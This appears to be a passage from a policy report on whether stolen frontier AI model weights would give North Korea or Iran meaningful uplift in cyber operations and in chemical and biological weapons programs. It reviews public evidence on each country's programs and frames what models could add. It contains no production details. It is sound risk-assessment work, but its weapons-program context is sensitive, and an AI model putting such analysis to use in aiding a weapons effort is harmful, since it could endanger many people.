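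Iran may gain more from such tools than North Korea. Its hackers have relied on stolen passwords and old software flaws, so a model that finds new flaws would give them an ability they lack. North Korea would gain speed and more convincing false identities, but it was already good at getting into companies. Neither country would gain a spy in a data centre or a tap on a foreign cable, which are the parts of OC4 that both lack.

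Defenders can use the same tools. Google DeepMind recommends only its "2+" level for models that would greatly help hackers, on the grounds that automated defence could offset the damage if someone stole one. That may be right for ordinary software, which its makers can repair once they know of a flaw. It is less reassuring for weights, because finding the flaw after a theft does not recover them.

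AI tools will also make criminal gangs more capable, which weakens the claim that North Korea is special. That claim depends on states being able to steal more than gangs can. If a gang of ten can soon do the digital part of an OC4 operation, developers will need much of SL4 just to keep out ordinary criminals.

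## What is known of North Korea's biological weapons program

The American government asserts that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons program. No government has published proof that the program has made a usable weapon, and outside specialists disagree about whether it is advanced, rudimentary or dormant. The argument about stolen weights depends on the program being active but short of skills.

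### The current American position

The U.S. State Department (2025), in its yearly report on arms control compliance, assesses that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" biological weapons program and is violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1987. The department judges that North Korea has had some capability since at least the 1960s, that its scientists can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use and genetically engineer organisms, and that they could probably build small devices for covert attacks. In 1990 North Korea told the convention's other members that it had nothing to report, and it has not filed a report since.

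The State Department uses "program" broadly. A program would probably include at least one of several things, such as weapons research, production facilities, military plans or actual use, so a government with a research team and no weapons could have one. In the same report, the department describes Russia's program as "highly capable" and able to produce and deploy weapons for a range of military purposes. It does not say that North Korea has stockpiled, tested or deployed biological weapons.

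In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China, Russia and North Korea probably all have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents. It added that North Korea, unlike the other two, is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. If that is right, the program is active. But pursuing these pathogens does not mean North Korea has them, and the unclassified assessment gives no evidence for the claim.

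### South Korea's assessments

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense used to make stronger claims than the US government, but has dropped several of them. *North Korea and Biological Weapons* (Harris, 2020), a review for 38 North at the Stimson Center, an American research organisation, gives the fullest history of both governments' statements. Harris coordinated US policy on the spread of chemical and biological weapons at the White House from 1993 to 2001.

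The ministry's 1997 white paper said that the North maintained several facilities for producing biological weapons. The 1998 edition added that the North had completed "live experiments" by the late 1980s. The 2001 white paper described a combined stockpile of 2,500 to 5,000 tons of chemical and biological weapons. A ministry handbook from the same year said that the stockpile was entirely chemical and that the North had one or two biological agents. The handbook also marked six research sites and three production sites on a map, without naming them. From 2006 the white papers no longer mentioned facilities or stocks, and listed only agents that the North could make or might be able to make.

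Other South Korean statements put the number of agents at about 13. The *North Korea Biological Overview* by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, traces a figure of more than 13 to parliamentary documents that the press reported in 2010. In June 2015 the ministry said that the North had 13 agents and could turn them into weapons within ten days. In April 2026 Yang's *North Korea's Countermeasures for Biological and Chemical Weapons Severely Lacking* attributed the same number to military authorities. NTI also says that North Korean scientists investigated 10 to 13 pathogens in the program's early years.

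The figure hardly changed over such a long period, so officials were probably repeating earlier estimates rather than drawing on new intelligence. Nobody has publicly explained why the reported number of agents rose from one or two in 2001 to 13 by 2010. The handbook may have counted finished agents, while later officials counted every pathogen in a laboratory's collection.

### How the American wording changed

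American agencies have described the program in very different ways since the 1990s. All but the last two rows of this table draw on Harris's review.

| Year | Agency | Public assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Defense Department | Offensive program since the early 1960s; probably able to make limited quantities of weapons |
| 2001 | Defense Department | "Rudimentary" infrastructure that could support production |
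| 2001 | State Department | Has developed and produced agents, and may have made weapons |
| 2004 | CIA | Building a legitimate biotechnology infrastructure that adds to its weapons potential |
| 2005 | CIA | Active program, possibly with weapons ready for use |
| 2005 | State Department | Information suggests a mature offensive program |
| 2010–2011 | State Department | Drops the charge of a treaty violation, then any link between research and weapons |
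| 2013 | Defense Department | Attributes allegations of a program to open-source reports from defectors |
| 2016 and 2018 | State Department | Discusses only Russia |
| 2018 | Director of National Intelligence | Longstanding capability |
| 2019–2020 | State Department | Again charges development, production and possible weapons, but admits "fragmented" insight |
| 2025 | State Department | Dedicated national program; able to produce agents and engineer organisms |
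| 2026 | Intelligence Community | Still pursuing contagious pathogens |

The CIA's testimony to Congress changed between 2004 and 2005, and Harris's review contains no public evidence that would explain the change. In 2019 the State Department accused North Korea of violating the treaty, while the Director of National Intelligence did not mention the subject in that year's testimony. The omission does not quite contradict the accusation, since the testimony covers threats all over the world and leaves out a great deal.

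Some of the changes in the State Department's reports probably had little to do with North Korea. In 2005 the department named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to Arms Control Today. By 2016 its report covered only Russia, and the department said it had too little information to include the others. In 2018 it said instead that it covered only Russia because some parts of a weapons program, such as research and planning, do not violate the treaty. The other country profiles returned together in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison of the 2018 and 2019 editions. That pattern is more likely to reflect a change in editorial or legal policy than new intelligence about each country.

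In 2019 the State Department cited "continued intelligence reporting" but kept the details for the classified version. The word "continued" suggests a steady flow of information rather than a new discovery. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified evidence was stronger than what the department had in 2010, when it withdrew the same charge.

The claim about genetic engineering is different, because the department names a source that others could look up, North Korea's State Academy of Sciences. Asia News Network's *North Korea can genetically engineer biological military products* (2024) shows that the claim was already in the previous year's edition. Gene editing is now routine in university laboratories in many countries, so the academy's reports are evidence that North Korea has competent molecular biologists, but not evidence of what they work on.

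The newest wording is also milder in one way. In 2019 the department accused North Korea of producing biological agents, whereas in 2025 it wrote that the country is able to produce them. It still found that North Korea had violated the treaty's main ban, but didn't specify which banned activities the country had carried out.

### Defectors and secret informants

Much of what outsiders believe about how the program is organised comes from defectors. In 1997 Ju-Hwal Choi, a former North Korean colonel, told the US Congress that a "Germ Research Institute" under the armed forces ministry led the work. A defector of Choi's rank could plausibly know that such an institute existed. But NTI finds no reliable, up-to-date information on which organisation is now responsible, and knowing how the program was organised in the 1990s does not help in judging the skills of today's staff.

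Another defector described seeing unspecified biological or chemical weapons fitted to drones and tested on animals, and several have alleged experiments on political prisoners. Nobody outside North Korea has been able to verify these accounts. Defectors may be repeating rumours, and some have reason to tell interviewers what they want to hear. The accounts of human testing could still be true, so "no known testing" means only that none has been confirmed.

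Reports from secret informants present the same difficulty. In 1994 the Defense Intelligence Agency, citing an anonymous source, reported that Russia had given North Korea the smallpox virus some years earlier. Journalists and officials have worried about this ever since. Without a second source, the report justifies further investigation but is not enough to conclude that North Korea has the virus.

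A defector from inside North Korea's laboratories would be very valuable. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological program largely because Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989. No comparable witness from North Korea is publicly known.

### Photographs, satellites and purchases

On 6 June 2015 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring the Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute, which officially makes biological pesticides. Melissa Hanham, an American specialist in weapons proliferation, studied the pictures for 38 North and concluded that the plant could also produce biological weapons agents in large quantities. The pictures are good evidence that North Korea had obtained modern equipment, but they cannot show what the staff do with it, because a pesticide plant and a weapons plant can use the same machines.

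The government also chose to release the pictures. Days earlier, news had broken that the US military might have shipped live anthrax to a base in South Korea by mistake. NTI reports that many people saw Kim's visit as a response. If so, North Korea may have wanted foreigners to suspect it had a weapons plant, whether or not it did.

Satellite images are less useful for studying biological weapons programs than nuclear ones. Analysts can recognise a reactor or a missile site from above, but a biological laboratory looks much like any other building. Images can show when it was built and what fences and traffic surround it, but not whether the work inside is on vaccines or weapons.

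Purchase records have similar limits. Japanese police found in 2006 that in 2002 a Tokyo company had sold North Korea a laboratory machine with civilian and military uses. NTI also describes earlier imports of bacterial cultures through Japan and elsewhere. These purchases show that sanctions and export controls don't block every sale. But hospitals and vaccine makers need the same goods, and the State Department itself wrote in 2005 that North Korea's vaccine program was largely consistent with its public health needs.

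Harris, drawing on the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American scholar who studies why weapons programs fail, argues that staff who have learned to run an industrial plant must adapt their skills to military work. This takes scientific expertise and a stable workplace with steady funding. Analysts can learn almost nothing about either from photographs and customs records.

### Vaccinated soldiers and allied precautions

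The US Army noted in 2020 that a North Korean soldier who had defected was vaccinated against anthrax. An army would have good reason to vaccinate its troops if it planned to use anthrax or feared that an enemy might. North Korea has long falsely accused the United States of waging germ warfare in the Korean War, and it teaches the claim to its people as history. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, suggested to Harris that North Korea is simply following the old Soviet bloc's vaccination policy. The United States also vaccinates its troops in South Korea against anthrax, so vaccination alone does not establish that a country has a weapons program.

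The precautions taken by North Korea's enemies are also indirect evidence, since governments that privately believed it had an advanced program would presumably prepare for it. The United States began vaccinating its forces in Korea against anthrax and smallpox in 2004, although officials attributed this to a larger vaccine supply. It also held biological defence exercises with South Korea from 2011 to 2016 and started a five-year project there in 2013 to better detect biological agents.

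South Korea did much less. It reportedly started to stockpile vaccines only in 2014, had 1,350 doses of anthrax vaccine by late 2017, and had not vaccinated its soldiers when Harris wrote. This suggests that the government most exposed to the threat did not consider it urgent. Seth Carus, another specialist Harris consulted, thought the delay might reflect culture and bureaucracy more than intelligence about the threat.

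The United States and South Korea now prepare together more actively for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks. They held discussion exercises on defending against such attacks in 2024, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. By September 2026, North Korea had warned that this cooperation could trigger a nuclear response, according to *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (Reddy, 2026). Because these preparations cover several kinds of weapon, they are poor evidence of what either ally thinks about the biological program in particular.

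### Reasons to think the program is weak

Analysts who doubt North Korea's abilities point to its scientists' working conditions. North Korean biologists publish little in international journals, which suggests they have few chances to learn from foreign colleagues. Sanctions make equipment and spare parts slow and expensive to get. The electricity supply is unreliable, and biological work can depend on constant refrigeration and ventilation. The health system is poor, so there are fewer experienced laboratory workers to recruit. Also, no outsider has confirmed a test of a biological weapon.

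North Korea's vaccine work is mixed evidence of its ability in applied biology. According to NTI, its scientists reportedly developed a hepatitis B vaccine in 1999. In July 2020 the government announced a candidate COVID-19 vaccine, but no finished product seems to have followed, although the country badly needed one when it admitted to a large outbreak in 2022. North Korea seems to have failed, in an emergency, to take a product from the laboratory to reliable production, which is hard for any biotechnology program.

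Most of these limits apply to the country as a whole and may not apply to a favoured military institute, which could have its own generators, first choice of graduates and smuggled equipment. North Korea built nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles while much of its population lacked steady electricity, so general poverty is weak evidence that a secret, high-priority program lacks resources. Scientists on a weapons program would not publish their main results anywhere, and foreign databases miss much of what North Koreans publish at home. Biological tests can also be small and take place indoors, which makes them harder to detect than nuclear tests, which seismometers around the world pick up.

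The lack of foreign teachers is a more persuasive sign of weakness. NTI describes the biological program as mostly home-grown, unlike the chemical one, and scientists who developed their methods alone are likely to be short of tacit knowledge. This isolation may be ending. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* notes that the treaty North Korea signed with Russia in 2024 provides for joint research in biology and AI. Russia has the experience North Korea lacks, but there is no public evidence that Russia has shared any of it for weapons.

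### The case that the program is advanced

Andrew Weber, who worked on biological threats at the Pentagon under President Obama, believes the public record understates the program. He says that new intelligence around 2010 confirmed that the program was advanced and that South Koreans and American troops were vulnerable to a covert attack. Weber and Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst at RAND, warned in 2020 that the pandemic might give North Korea the equipment and know-how to develop a new disease resembling COVID-19. Long articles in The Washington Post, The New York Times and Politico between 2017 and 2020 presented a similar view of the threat.

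Weber's opinion deserves weight because someone in that post could see secret reports, while Harris worked from public documents. Biological work is also easy to hide, and American agencies have admitted that their information about it is fragmentary. The recent claims about genetic engineering and contagious pathogens fit an ambitious program better than a dormant one.

Official statements from 2010 onward fit poorly with Weber's account, however. The State Department withdrew its charge of a treaty violation in 2010, the year the intelligence supposedly arrived, and in 2013 the Pentagon attributed the allegations to defectors. Agencies might have played down a sensitive discovery in public to protect its source. Harris notes that access to such intelligence became even more restricted after the United States misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. Weber also says that the joint exercises responded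 directly to the 2010 intelligence, but South Korean experts linked them to outbreaks of Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome. Both explanations could be true, since an exercise needs the support of people with different concerns.

The fear that North Korea would use the pandemic to obtain weapons technology looks weaker now than it did in 2020. Harris argued at the time that other countries would make vaccines so quickly that nobody would have to relax sanctions to let North Korea produce its own. Six years later, there is still no public sign that North Korea used the pandemic this way.

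Harris concluded that nothing in the official public record showed an advanced program. That still holds, because even the 2025 and 2026 assessments describe capabilities and ambitions, not working weapons. But Harris also thought the program might never have got beyond planning, or might have essentially ended. Those possibilities are now harder to reconcile with what American agencies assert, though the agencies could be wrong, as they were about Iraq in 2003.

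### What "weak" rests on

Analysts infer that North Korea's biological weapons program is weak because they have not seen signs of success. Nobody has observed the country trying and failing to make a biological weapon. The strength of this inference depends on how likely analysts would be to see such signs if the program were strong.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking an advanced program and a weak one equally likely, and that by now an advanced program would have had a 40 percent chance of producing some public sign, such as a confirmed test, an accident or a defecting scientist, and a weak one a 10 percent chance. The chance of seeing no sign is then 60 percent if the program is advanced and 90 percent if it is weak. Seeing none should therefore raise the analyst's probability that the program is weak only from 50 to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). If an advanced program would have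 had an 80 percent chance of producing a sign, seeing none would raise that probability to about 82 percent.

These numbers are invented, but North Korea is one of the most closed societies in the world, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth. The lack of evidence should therefore change opinions only a little. People who confidently call the program weak must get much of that confidence from what they already believed about the country.

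North Korea fits this report's definition of a weak program, but that definition depends on what a state has demonstrated, so it covers both a struggling program and a successful secret one. The difference matters for the argument about theft, because a team that already had working weapons would need much less help from a model, and a team with no real capability could not use the help. NTI cites a 2017 study from Harvard's Belfer Center that takes a middle view. It concluded that North Korea probably has several pathogens and suitable dual-use facilities, but that nobody outside the country knows how far it has gone in turning them into weapons. The public evidence supports this view somewhat better than either alternative.

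### The chemical program

The evidence for North Korea's chemical weapons is much stronger. The country has never joined the CWC, and in February 2017 its agents killed Kim Jong Nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysian authorities identified the poison as the nerve agent VX. North Korea denied involvement. The killing left physical evidence that foreign chemists could analyse, and no equivalent exists for the biological program. Margaret Kosal, an American specialist who advised two US administrations on chemical weapons, told the German broadcaster DW in May 2026 that the killing confirmed that North Korea can make and has made chemical weapons.

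One murder is not evidence of a large chemical arsenal, because it takes only a tiny amount. The usual estimate of North Korea's chemical arsenal is 2,500 to 5,000 tons. The US Army gave that estimate in 2020 and called the stockpile the third largest in the world, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Department of Defense Estimates North Korea Has Up to 60 Nuclear Weapons*. A Korean-language study published by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research organisation, gives the same range and describes the size of the biological arsenal as unknown.

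That range is at least 25 years old, since it appeared in South Korea's 2001 white paper. Yang's *North Korea Ranks 3rd Globally in Biochemical Forces* also estimates production capacity at about 4,500 tons in peacetime and 12,000 in wartime, presumably per year. At the peacetime rate, North Korea could match even the largest estimate of its stockpile with little more than a year's production. Either the plants have mostly stood idle or made other products, or the stockpile estimate is out of date. The chemical program certainly exists, but its size is much less certain than the repeated figures suggest.

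Project Anthracite, a multi-year open-source study led by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, used more than 30,000 patents and journal articles to map the connections between North Korean factories, universities and state research institutes. In findings published by 38 North in May 2026, the researchers concluded that these organisations have the equipment and raw materials to make several chemical agents, but cautioned that this does not prove production. They were impressed that many separate signs pointed to the same industrial capability, though no single one was decisive.

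Many of those signs would also appear in any country with a large chemical industry, so the study is stronger evidence that North Korea has the means to make chemical weapons than that it makes them. It is convincing mainly because the 2017 killing had already shown that North Korea was willing to use a chemical weapon. A similar study of North Korea's biological capabilities would be worth doing, but it would have no confirmed attack to support it. Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, a specialist in military affairs at Tokyo International University, told DW that outsiders do not know how effective even North Korea's chemical weapons would be or how well it could deliver them.

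North Korea has made nerve agents, nuclear warheads and long-range missiles, so it can clearly organise difficult technical work in secret, although it had more foreign help with some of that work. If its biological program is as weak as it appears, the cause may be a lack of interest as much as a lack of skill.

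## Iran's chemical and biological weapons status

The United States accuses Iran of running an active chemical weapons program, but it has not accused Iran of running a biological one. Iran's civilian scientists also appear much more capable than North Korea's. The argument about stolen weights applies only to a government whose biological program is held back by a lack of skills, so it fits Iran poorly.

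### Iraq's attacks and Iran's own weapons

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and civilians during their war of 1980 to 1988, causing tens of thousands of casualties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft bombed Sardasht, a town in north-western Iran, with mustard agent. Iranian diplomats regularly cite these attacks when other governments accuse Iran of making chemical weapons.

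Iran responded by developing its own chemical weapons. American intelligence agencies assessed in 1988 that Iran had begun the work in 1983 and that its forces had used the weapons from 1987, according to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. A UN investigation could not establish whether Iran had used chemical weapons.

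*Compliance With the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2022), a State Department report reproduced by Iran Watch, describes physical evidence that Iran at least filled chemical munitions. In 1991 UN inspectors in Iraq found 165 mortar rounds containing mustard agent. The Iraqis said the rounds were Iranian, and laboratory tests suggested that Iraq had not made them. In 2011 Libya's new government declared 517 artillery shells and eight bombs holding 1.3 tons of mustard agent, in cases with Persian markings. The department believes that Iran sent them to Libya in 1987. Iran has never declared such a transfer.

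Iran ratified the CWC in November 1997. In confidential declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, it reportedly admitted to a limited wartime program that it had since abandoned. It declared no remaining weapons or stocks of agent.

American agencies believed that the program had been much larger. In 1993 the director of central intelligence estimated that Iran had made several hundred tons of agent since 1984, and possibly 2,000. In 1996 the estimate was 1,000 tons a year. By 2006 the director described only a "small, covert" stockpile, and in 2007 the emphasis moved to Iran's ability to make agents if needed. These estimates of quantity are hard to reconcile, although FDD calls the American findings consistent over the decades. Either the figures from the 1990s were too high or Iran secretly got rid of most of its stock.

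Iran has also belonged to the BWC since 1973, but that treaty has no inspectors. The CWC provides for inspections, and in 2015 Iran had around 100 chemical plants open to them, plus fewer than ten that handled more sensitive chemicals, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What should be done about Iran’s potential secret chemical and biological weapons* (2026).

### Two findings of different strength

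The US State Department judges Iran's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons treaties separately. The chemical finding comes from its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) and from *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine* (Shampaine, 2025), the American ambassador's speech to an OPCW meeting in July 2025. The biological findings come from the department's 2025 report that also covers North Korea.

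| Subject | American judgment | Alleges a current program? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, chemical | "Certifies that Iran is in non-compliance"; has "an active chemical weapons program" | Yes |
| Iran, biological | Activities "continue to raise concerns"; Iran "has not abandoned its intention" to do offensive research | No |
| North Korea, biological | "Has an offensive BW program" and is in violation | Yes |

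The chemical finding has four grounds. Three are Iran's failures to declare the transfer to Libya, some of its riot-control agents, and the plants that filled its wartime munitions. The fourth, and the only one that concerns new weapons, is its pursuit of pharmaceutical-based agents "for offensive purposes". The grounds do not include an undeclared stockpile, which the department still raised in 2018.

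According to the U.S. State Department, Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate research into a capability to produce lethal biological agents if its leaders demand it. But the department does not know whether the leaders have ordered anyone to maintain that flexibility. It defines a biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" to obtain agents for use as weapons, and on the public evidence, Iran does not meet that definition.

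The department bases its concerns on Iran's advanced toxin research, its ability to produce on demand, and work at military-linked universities on bioregulators, natural substances that control the body's functions. Since 2011, Iran has filed only two of the yearly reports that BWC members are supposed to exchange, and both were incomplete. Missing reports make it harder to confirm that work is innocent, but many other members also fail to file.

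Other sources make stronger claims than the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (2026) refers to American assessments of Iranian noncompliance with both treaties, although the department reported only "concerns" in its 2025 finding on the BWC. In The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's chemical, biological weapons programs may pose global threat*, a researcher at UANI, an American group that campaigns against Iran's government, says Iran has pursued both programs for more than four decades.

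The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, alleges that Iranian military researchers have studied several dangerous bacteria. The group revealed Iran's secret nuclear site at Natanz in 2002, so its claims deserve checking. But it wants to bring down the government, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. Even if the allegation is true, the research could be defensive, because countries also study bacteria to prepare treatments for the infections they cause.

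### The pharmaceutical-based agents

American suspicions that Iran was adapting medical drugs as weapons grew stronger over about ten years. The State Department's 2015 report mentioned work on highly potent drugs. In 2019 the department had "serious concerns" that Iran was pursuing such drugs for offensive purposes, according to Iran Watch's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2019). In 2024 it made the allegation a formal ground for finding Iran non-compliant.

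The department says that the IRGC's Imam Hossein University and the defence ministry's Malek Ashtar University of Technology have both researched incapacitating chemicals since 2005. The Shahid Meisami Group, a defence company, allegedly tested and produced such agents for the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, a defence ministry body known by its Persian initials, SPND.

Some of the evidence is public. Iranian scientists published papers that mentioned the possible use of these drugs as weapons. One paper cited the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces pumped an opioid into the building and about 130 hostages died. In 2014 the chemistry department at Imam Hossein University tried to buy more than 10,000 effective doses of a sedative from Chinese exporters. Iran Watch quotes the State Department as saying that the amount was too large for the stated research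 and that the chemists had little history of medical or veterinary work.

The most specific evidence is a leak from September 2023, when Lab Dookhtegan, a group that presents itself as hackers opposed to Iran's state hackers, posted what it said were confidential documents from an Iranian military university. The documents described the production and testing of prototype grenades meant to spread a sedative. Shampaine said that they had confirmed earlier American concerns. If they are genuine, they are much stronger evidence than the papers, because a sedative grenade has no medical use. The public case therefore depends heavily on whether the leak is authentic. The American government accepts that it is, and may have secret intelligence to support that judgment.

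The United States has sanctioned bodies connected with this work three times. It sanctioned SPND in 2014 for its links to weapons of mass destruction, the Shahid Meisami Group and its director, Mehran Babri, in December 2020, and the Hakiman Shargh Research Company in July 2024. The US State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Target Iran's Chemical Weapons Research* (2024) gives the reason for the July 2024 sanctions as "chemical weapons research and development" but does not describe what the company had done.

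Israel's representative told the OPCW in July 2025 that Iran now appeared to have produced munitions containing an opioid, whereas American statements describe only development and prototypes. Israel also suspects that Iran supplied such weapons to the former Syrian government and to Iraqi militias. Several groups and individuals allege that Iran may have used poisonous chemicals on its own protesters in January 2026, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

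Iran seems to have made progress on these agents without AI. The drugs already existed, and the alleged prototypes date from 2023 or earlier, when the best models were far weaker than today's. A stolen model might speed up such work, but the agents in the American finding are mainly for incapacitating people in a limited area, whereas the argument about stolen weights concerns mass-casualty biological weapons.

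### Denials and outside opinion

Iran denies all these allegations. In July 2024 Iran's delegation to the OPCW (2024) said the claim about pharmaceutical-based agents "seems a joke" and that the United States was using it to justify sanctions on medicines for the victims of Iraq's attacks. A year later Iran's delegation to the OPCW (2025) said that hundreds of inspections had confirmed that its chemical activities were peaceful, and that the United States had offered no independently verified evidence. Iran has also accused the United States of continuing its own work on incapacitating agents. In November 2026 Iran compared American claims about possible chemical and biological weapons to the intelligence failures before the Iraq war, according to Israel National News' *Iran denies chemical weapons allegations* (2026).

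The inspections are a limited defence because routine visits go to places a government has declared. Before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, another member would have to request a challenge inspection. FDD notes that no member has ever done so, partly for fear that the accused country would refuse or retaliate. The United States has accused Iran for years without requesting one, and the two governments last held direct talks about compliance in 2004. The OPCW has therefore neither confirmed nor disproved the allegation.

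Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent specialist in chemical disarmament, describes in CBRNe World (2025) how Iran has also changed its position on the drugs themselves. The head of Iran's CWC authority once told a British researcher that Iranian police neither had nor used incapacitating chemicals, and that Iran would respond positively to a ban on them for law enforcement. But in March 2021 Iran gave 14 arguments against a draft decision restricting the aerosol use of such drugs. The OPCW's members adopted the decision later that year over the opposition of Iran, Russia, China and Syria. Iran said it objected to rewriting the treaty. A country with no such weapons could make the same legal argument, but it fits poorly with Iran's earlier promise.

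Zanders accepts that the evidence raises a concern that CWC members should investigate, but not that these weapons have been shown to pose a grave danger to other countries. He criticises an article in *CTC Sentinel*, a journal of the US Military Academy, for moving from doubts about compliance to predictions of attack. The article also dated a CIA document to 2010, the year the agency declassified it, although it was written in 1988. Zanders wrote before Israel alleged in 2025 that Iran had produced munitions, but Israel has not published evidence that would answer his criticism.

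An investigation now looks less likely because the OPCW is short of money. Its budget crisis is due largely to missing American payments, according to a Reuters report cited in *Araghchi* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran's foreign minister accused Washington of crippling the organisation. *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, an opinion article in the Israeli newspaper The Jerusalem Post, urged the United States to pay. Iran has a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council until 2028.

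### Strikes since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, mainly to destroy its nuclear program and missiles. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire ended the fighting two days later. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second, longer campaign, which was still going on at the start of April. Talks followed, but by December President Trump was saying the United States did not need a deal, and he had told the vice president to turn to domestic issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*.

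Several places linked to the alleged chemical program were among the targets, some of which critics of Iran also connect with biological work.

| Site | Fighting | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Shahid Meisami Research Complex | June 2025 | Israel says it destroyed laboratories and production halls; independent researchers confirmed widespread damage |
| SPND | June 2025 | Reportedly a target; effect unclear |
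| Imam Hossein University | 2025 | Hit, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation |
| Malek Ashtar University | From February 2026 | Hit, according to the same institute |
| Two suspected laboratories in Karaj, near Tehran | From February 2026 | Explosions in the city; no confirmation that either laboratory was hit |

Only the first row has good public evidence of serious damage to an alleged weapons site. Both universities have many departments, so a strike on either campus may have missed the chemists. Imam Hossein University is also suspected of nuclear work, which may have been the target there. The Congressional Research Service warned in March that continuing operations could make it harder to assess the damage on site and to keep dangerous materials under control.

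FDD analyst Andrea Stricker writes in JNS's *The lesser known but real threats posed by Iran's chemical weapons program* that Israel damaged key parts of the program, but Iran will almost certainly try to restore them if it can. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says bombing can destroy buildings but is unlikely to eliminate what Iranian scientists know.

This limits what a stolen model could do for Iran. A government that has lost laboratories but kept its scientists needs equipment, materials and somewhere safe to work, and a model provides none of them. A model could help more if the strikes had killed many of the specialists, as Israel's attacks on nuclear scientists did in June 2025, but public accounts of the strikes on suspected chemical and biological sites mostly describe damage to buildings.

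### Why "weak" fits Iran less well

Iran has made vaccines since the 1920s, when the Pasteur Institute of Iran and the Razi institute opened. Its factories produce most of the medicines Iranians take, including copies of drugs made in living cells. Iran ranks among the top 20 countries by number of scientific papers, and many of its scientists have trained or worked abroad.

Iran developed several COVID-19 vaccines under heavy sanctions, whereas North Korea does not seem to have finished its own. Iranian regulators approved a domestic vaccine, COVIran Barekat, in June 2021, and several others followed. Iranian teams took several products from the laboratory through human trials and into factories, although most of the doses Iranians received were Chinese.

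One of those vaccines, Fakhravac, came from SPND, the defence ministry body that the United States links to pharmaceutical-based agents. Making a vaccine is legitimate and is not evidence of a biological weapons program, but Fakhravac shows that an Iranian military organisation could assemble a team able to turn a difficult biological project into a usable product. No North Korean military institute is publicly known to have done anything comparable.

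Civilian skill does not automatically transfer to weapons work, as Harris argued about North Korea, and a vaccine team has no experience of turning a pathogen into a weapon. A model might help with that step. But Iran already has many trained people who can consult foreign colleagues and read the same literature, so a model would supply less missing expertise there than it might in North Korea. However, Chan and colleagues suggest that trained users get more out of a model than novices, which would make one more useful to Iran.

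The U.S. State Department treats a decision by Iran's leaders, rather than a lack of expertise, as the main uncertainty about Iran's biological work. If that is right, Iran does not currently meet the argument's third condition, a weapons program that added expertise would improve, because it has no confirmed biological program. It could meet the condition if its leaders ordered one, but its scientists would probably need a model less than North Korea's do.

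## What a model could add to a weak weapons program

A model can give a weapons program information and advice, which help only if a lack of expertise is one of the program's obstacles. Past state programs suggest that expertise is usually scarce, but also that much of it is hard to write down. The best laboratory trial of AI so far found no clear benefit. But it tested novices using models from mid-2025, and at least one developer now thinks its strongest models could help well-funded groups too.

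### What a program needs

| Need | What a weak state program probably has | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Some, through trade and smuggling, with delays and gaps | Advice, but no goods |
| Facilities | Laboratories, and civilian plants it could convert | Help with planning and maintenance, but no equipment |
| Staff | Trained scientists and technicians, few with weapons experience | Analysis that would otherwise take more specialists, but no hands |
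| Written knowledge | Most of the open scientific literature | A great deal, since it can find, translate and explain texts quickly |
| Tacit knowledge | Some from civilian work, little from weapons work or foreign colleagues | Part of it, though specialists dispute how much |
| Organisation | Whatever its leaders and security services allow | Very little |

A state already has some of the materials, facilities and trained staff that a terrorist group would struggle to get. Its scientists can also read the scientific literature without a model, though more slowly. A weak program could therefore gain most in tacit knowledge, where the evidence is also most disputed.

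A program needs all six, so its worst shortage limits what it can gain from a model, and even a very capable model might add little to a badly run program. As an invented example, suppose a program has a 30 percent chance of solving its technical problems and, separately, a 20 percent chance of being organised well enough to turn the solutions into a weapon. Its overall chance is 6 percent. A model that raised the chance of solving the technical problems to 60 percent would double the overall chance to 12 percent, but even a model that guaranteed solving them could not raise it above 20 percent.

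### The case from past programs

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose work Harris used in assessing North Korea, has made the fullest case that text cannot replace experience. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programs and that of the cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that a program's success depends more on whether skilled people stay together long enough to learn from one another than on its money, equipment and materials. Analysts had usually judged programs by those resources, which she considers poor guides to success.

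The American program, which ended in 1969, kept many of its scientists and engineers at one site in Maryland, where they could solve problems together. The Soviet program was far larger but divided its work among institutes whose staff knew little about the other institutes. In the 1980s it moved production of an existing weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received written procedures but also needed specialists who had worked on the weapon elsewhere, and even with their help it took several years to succeed.

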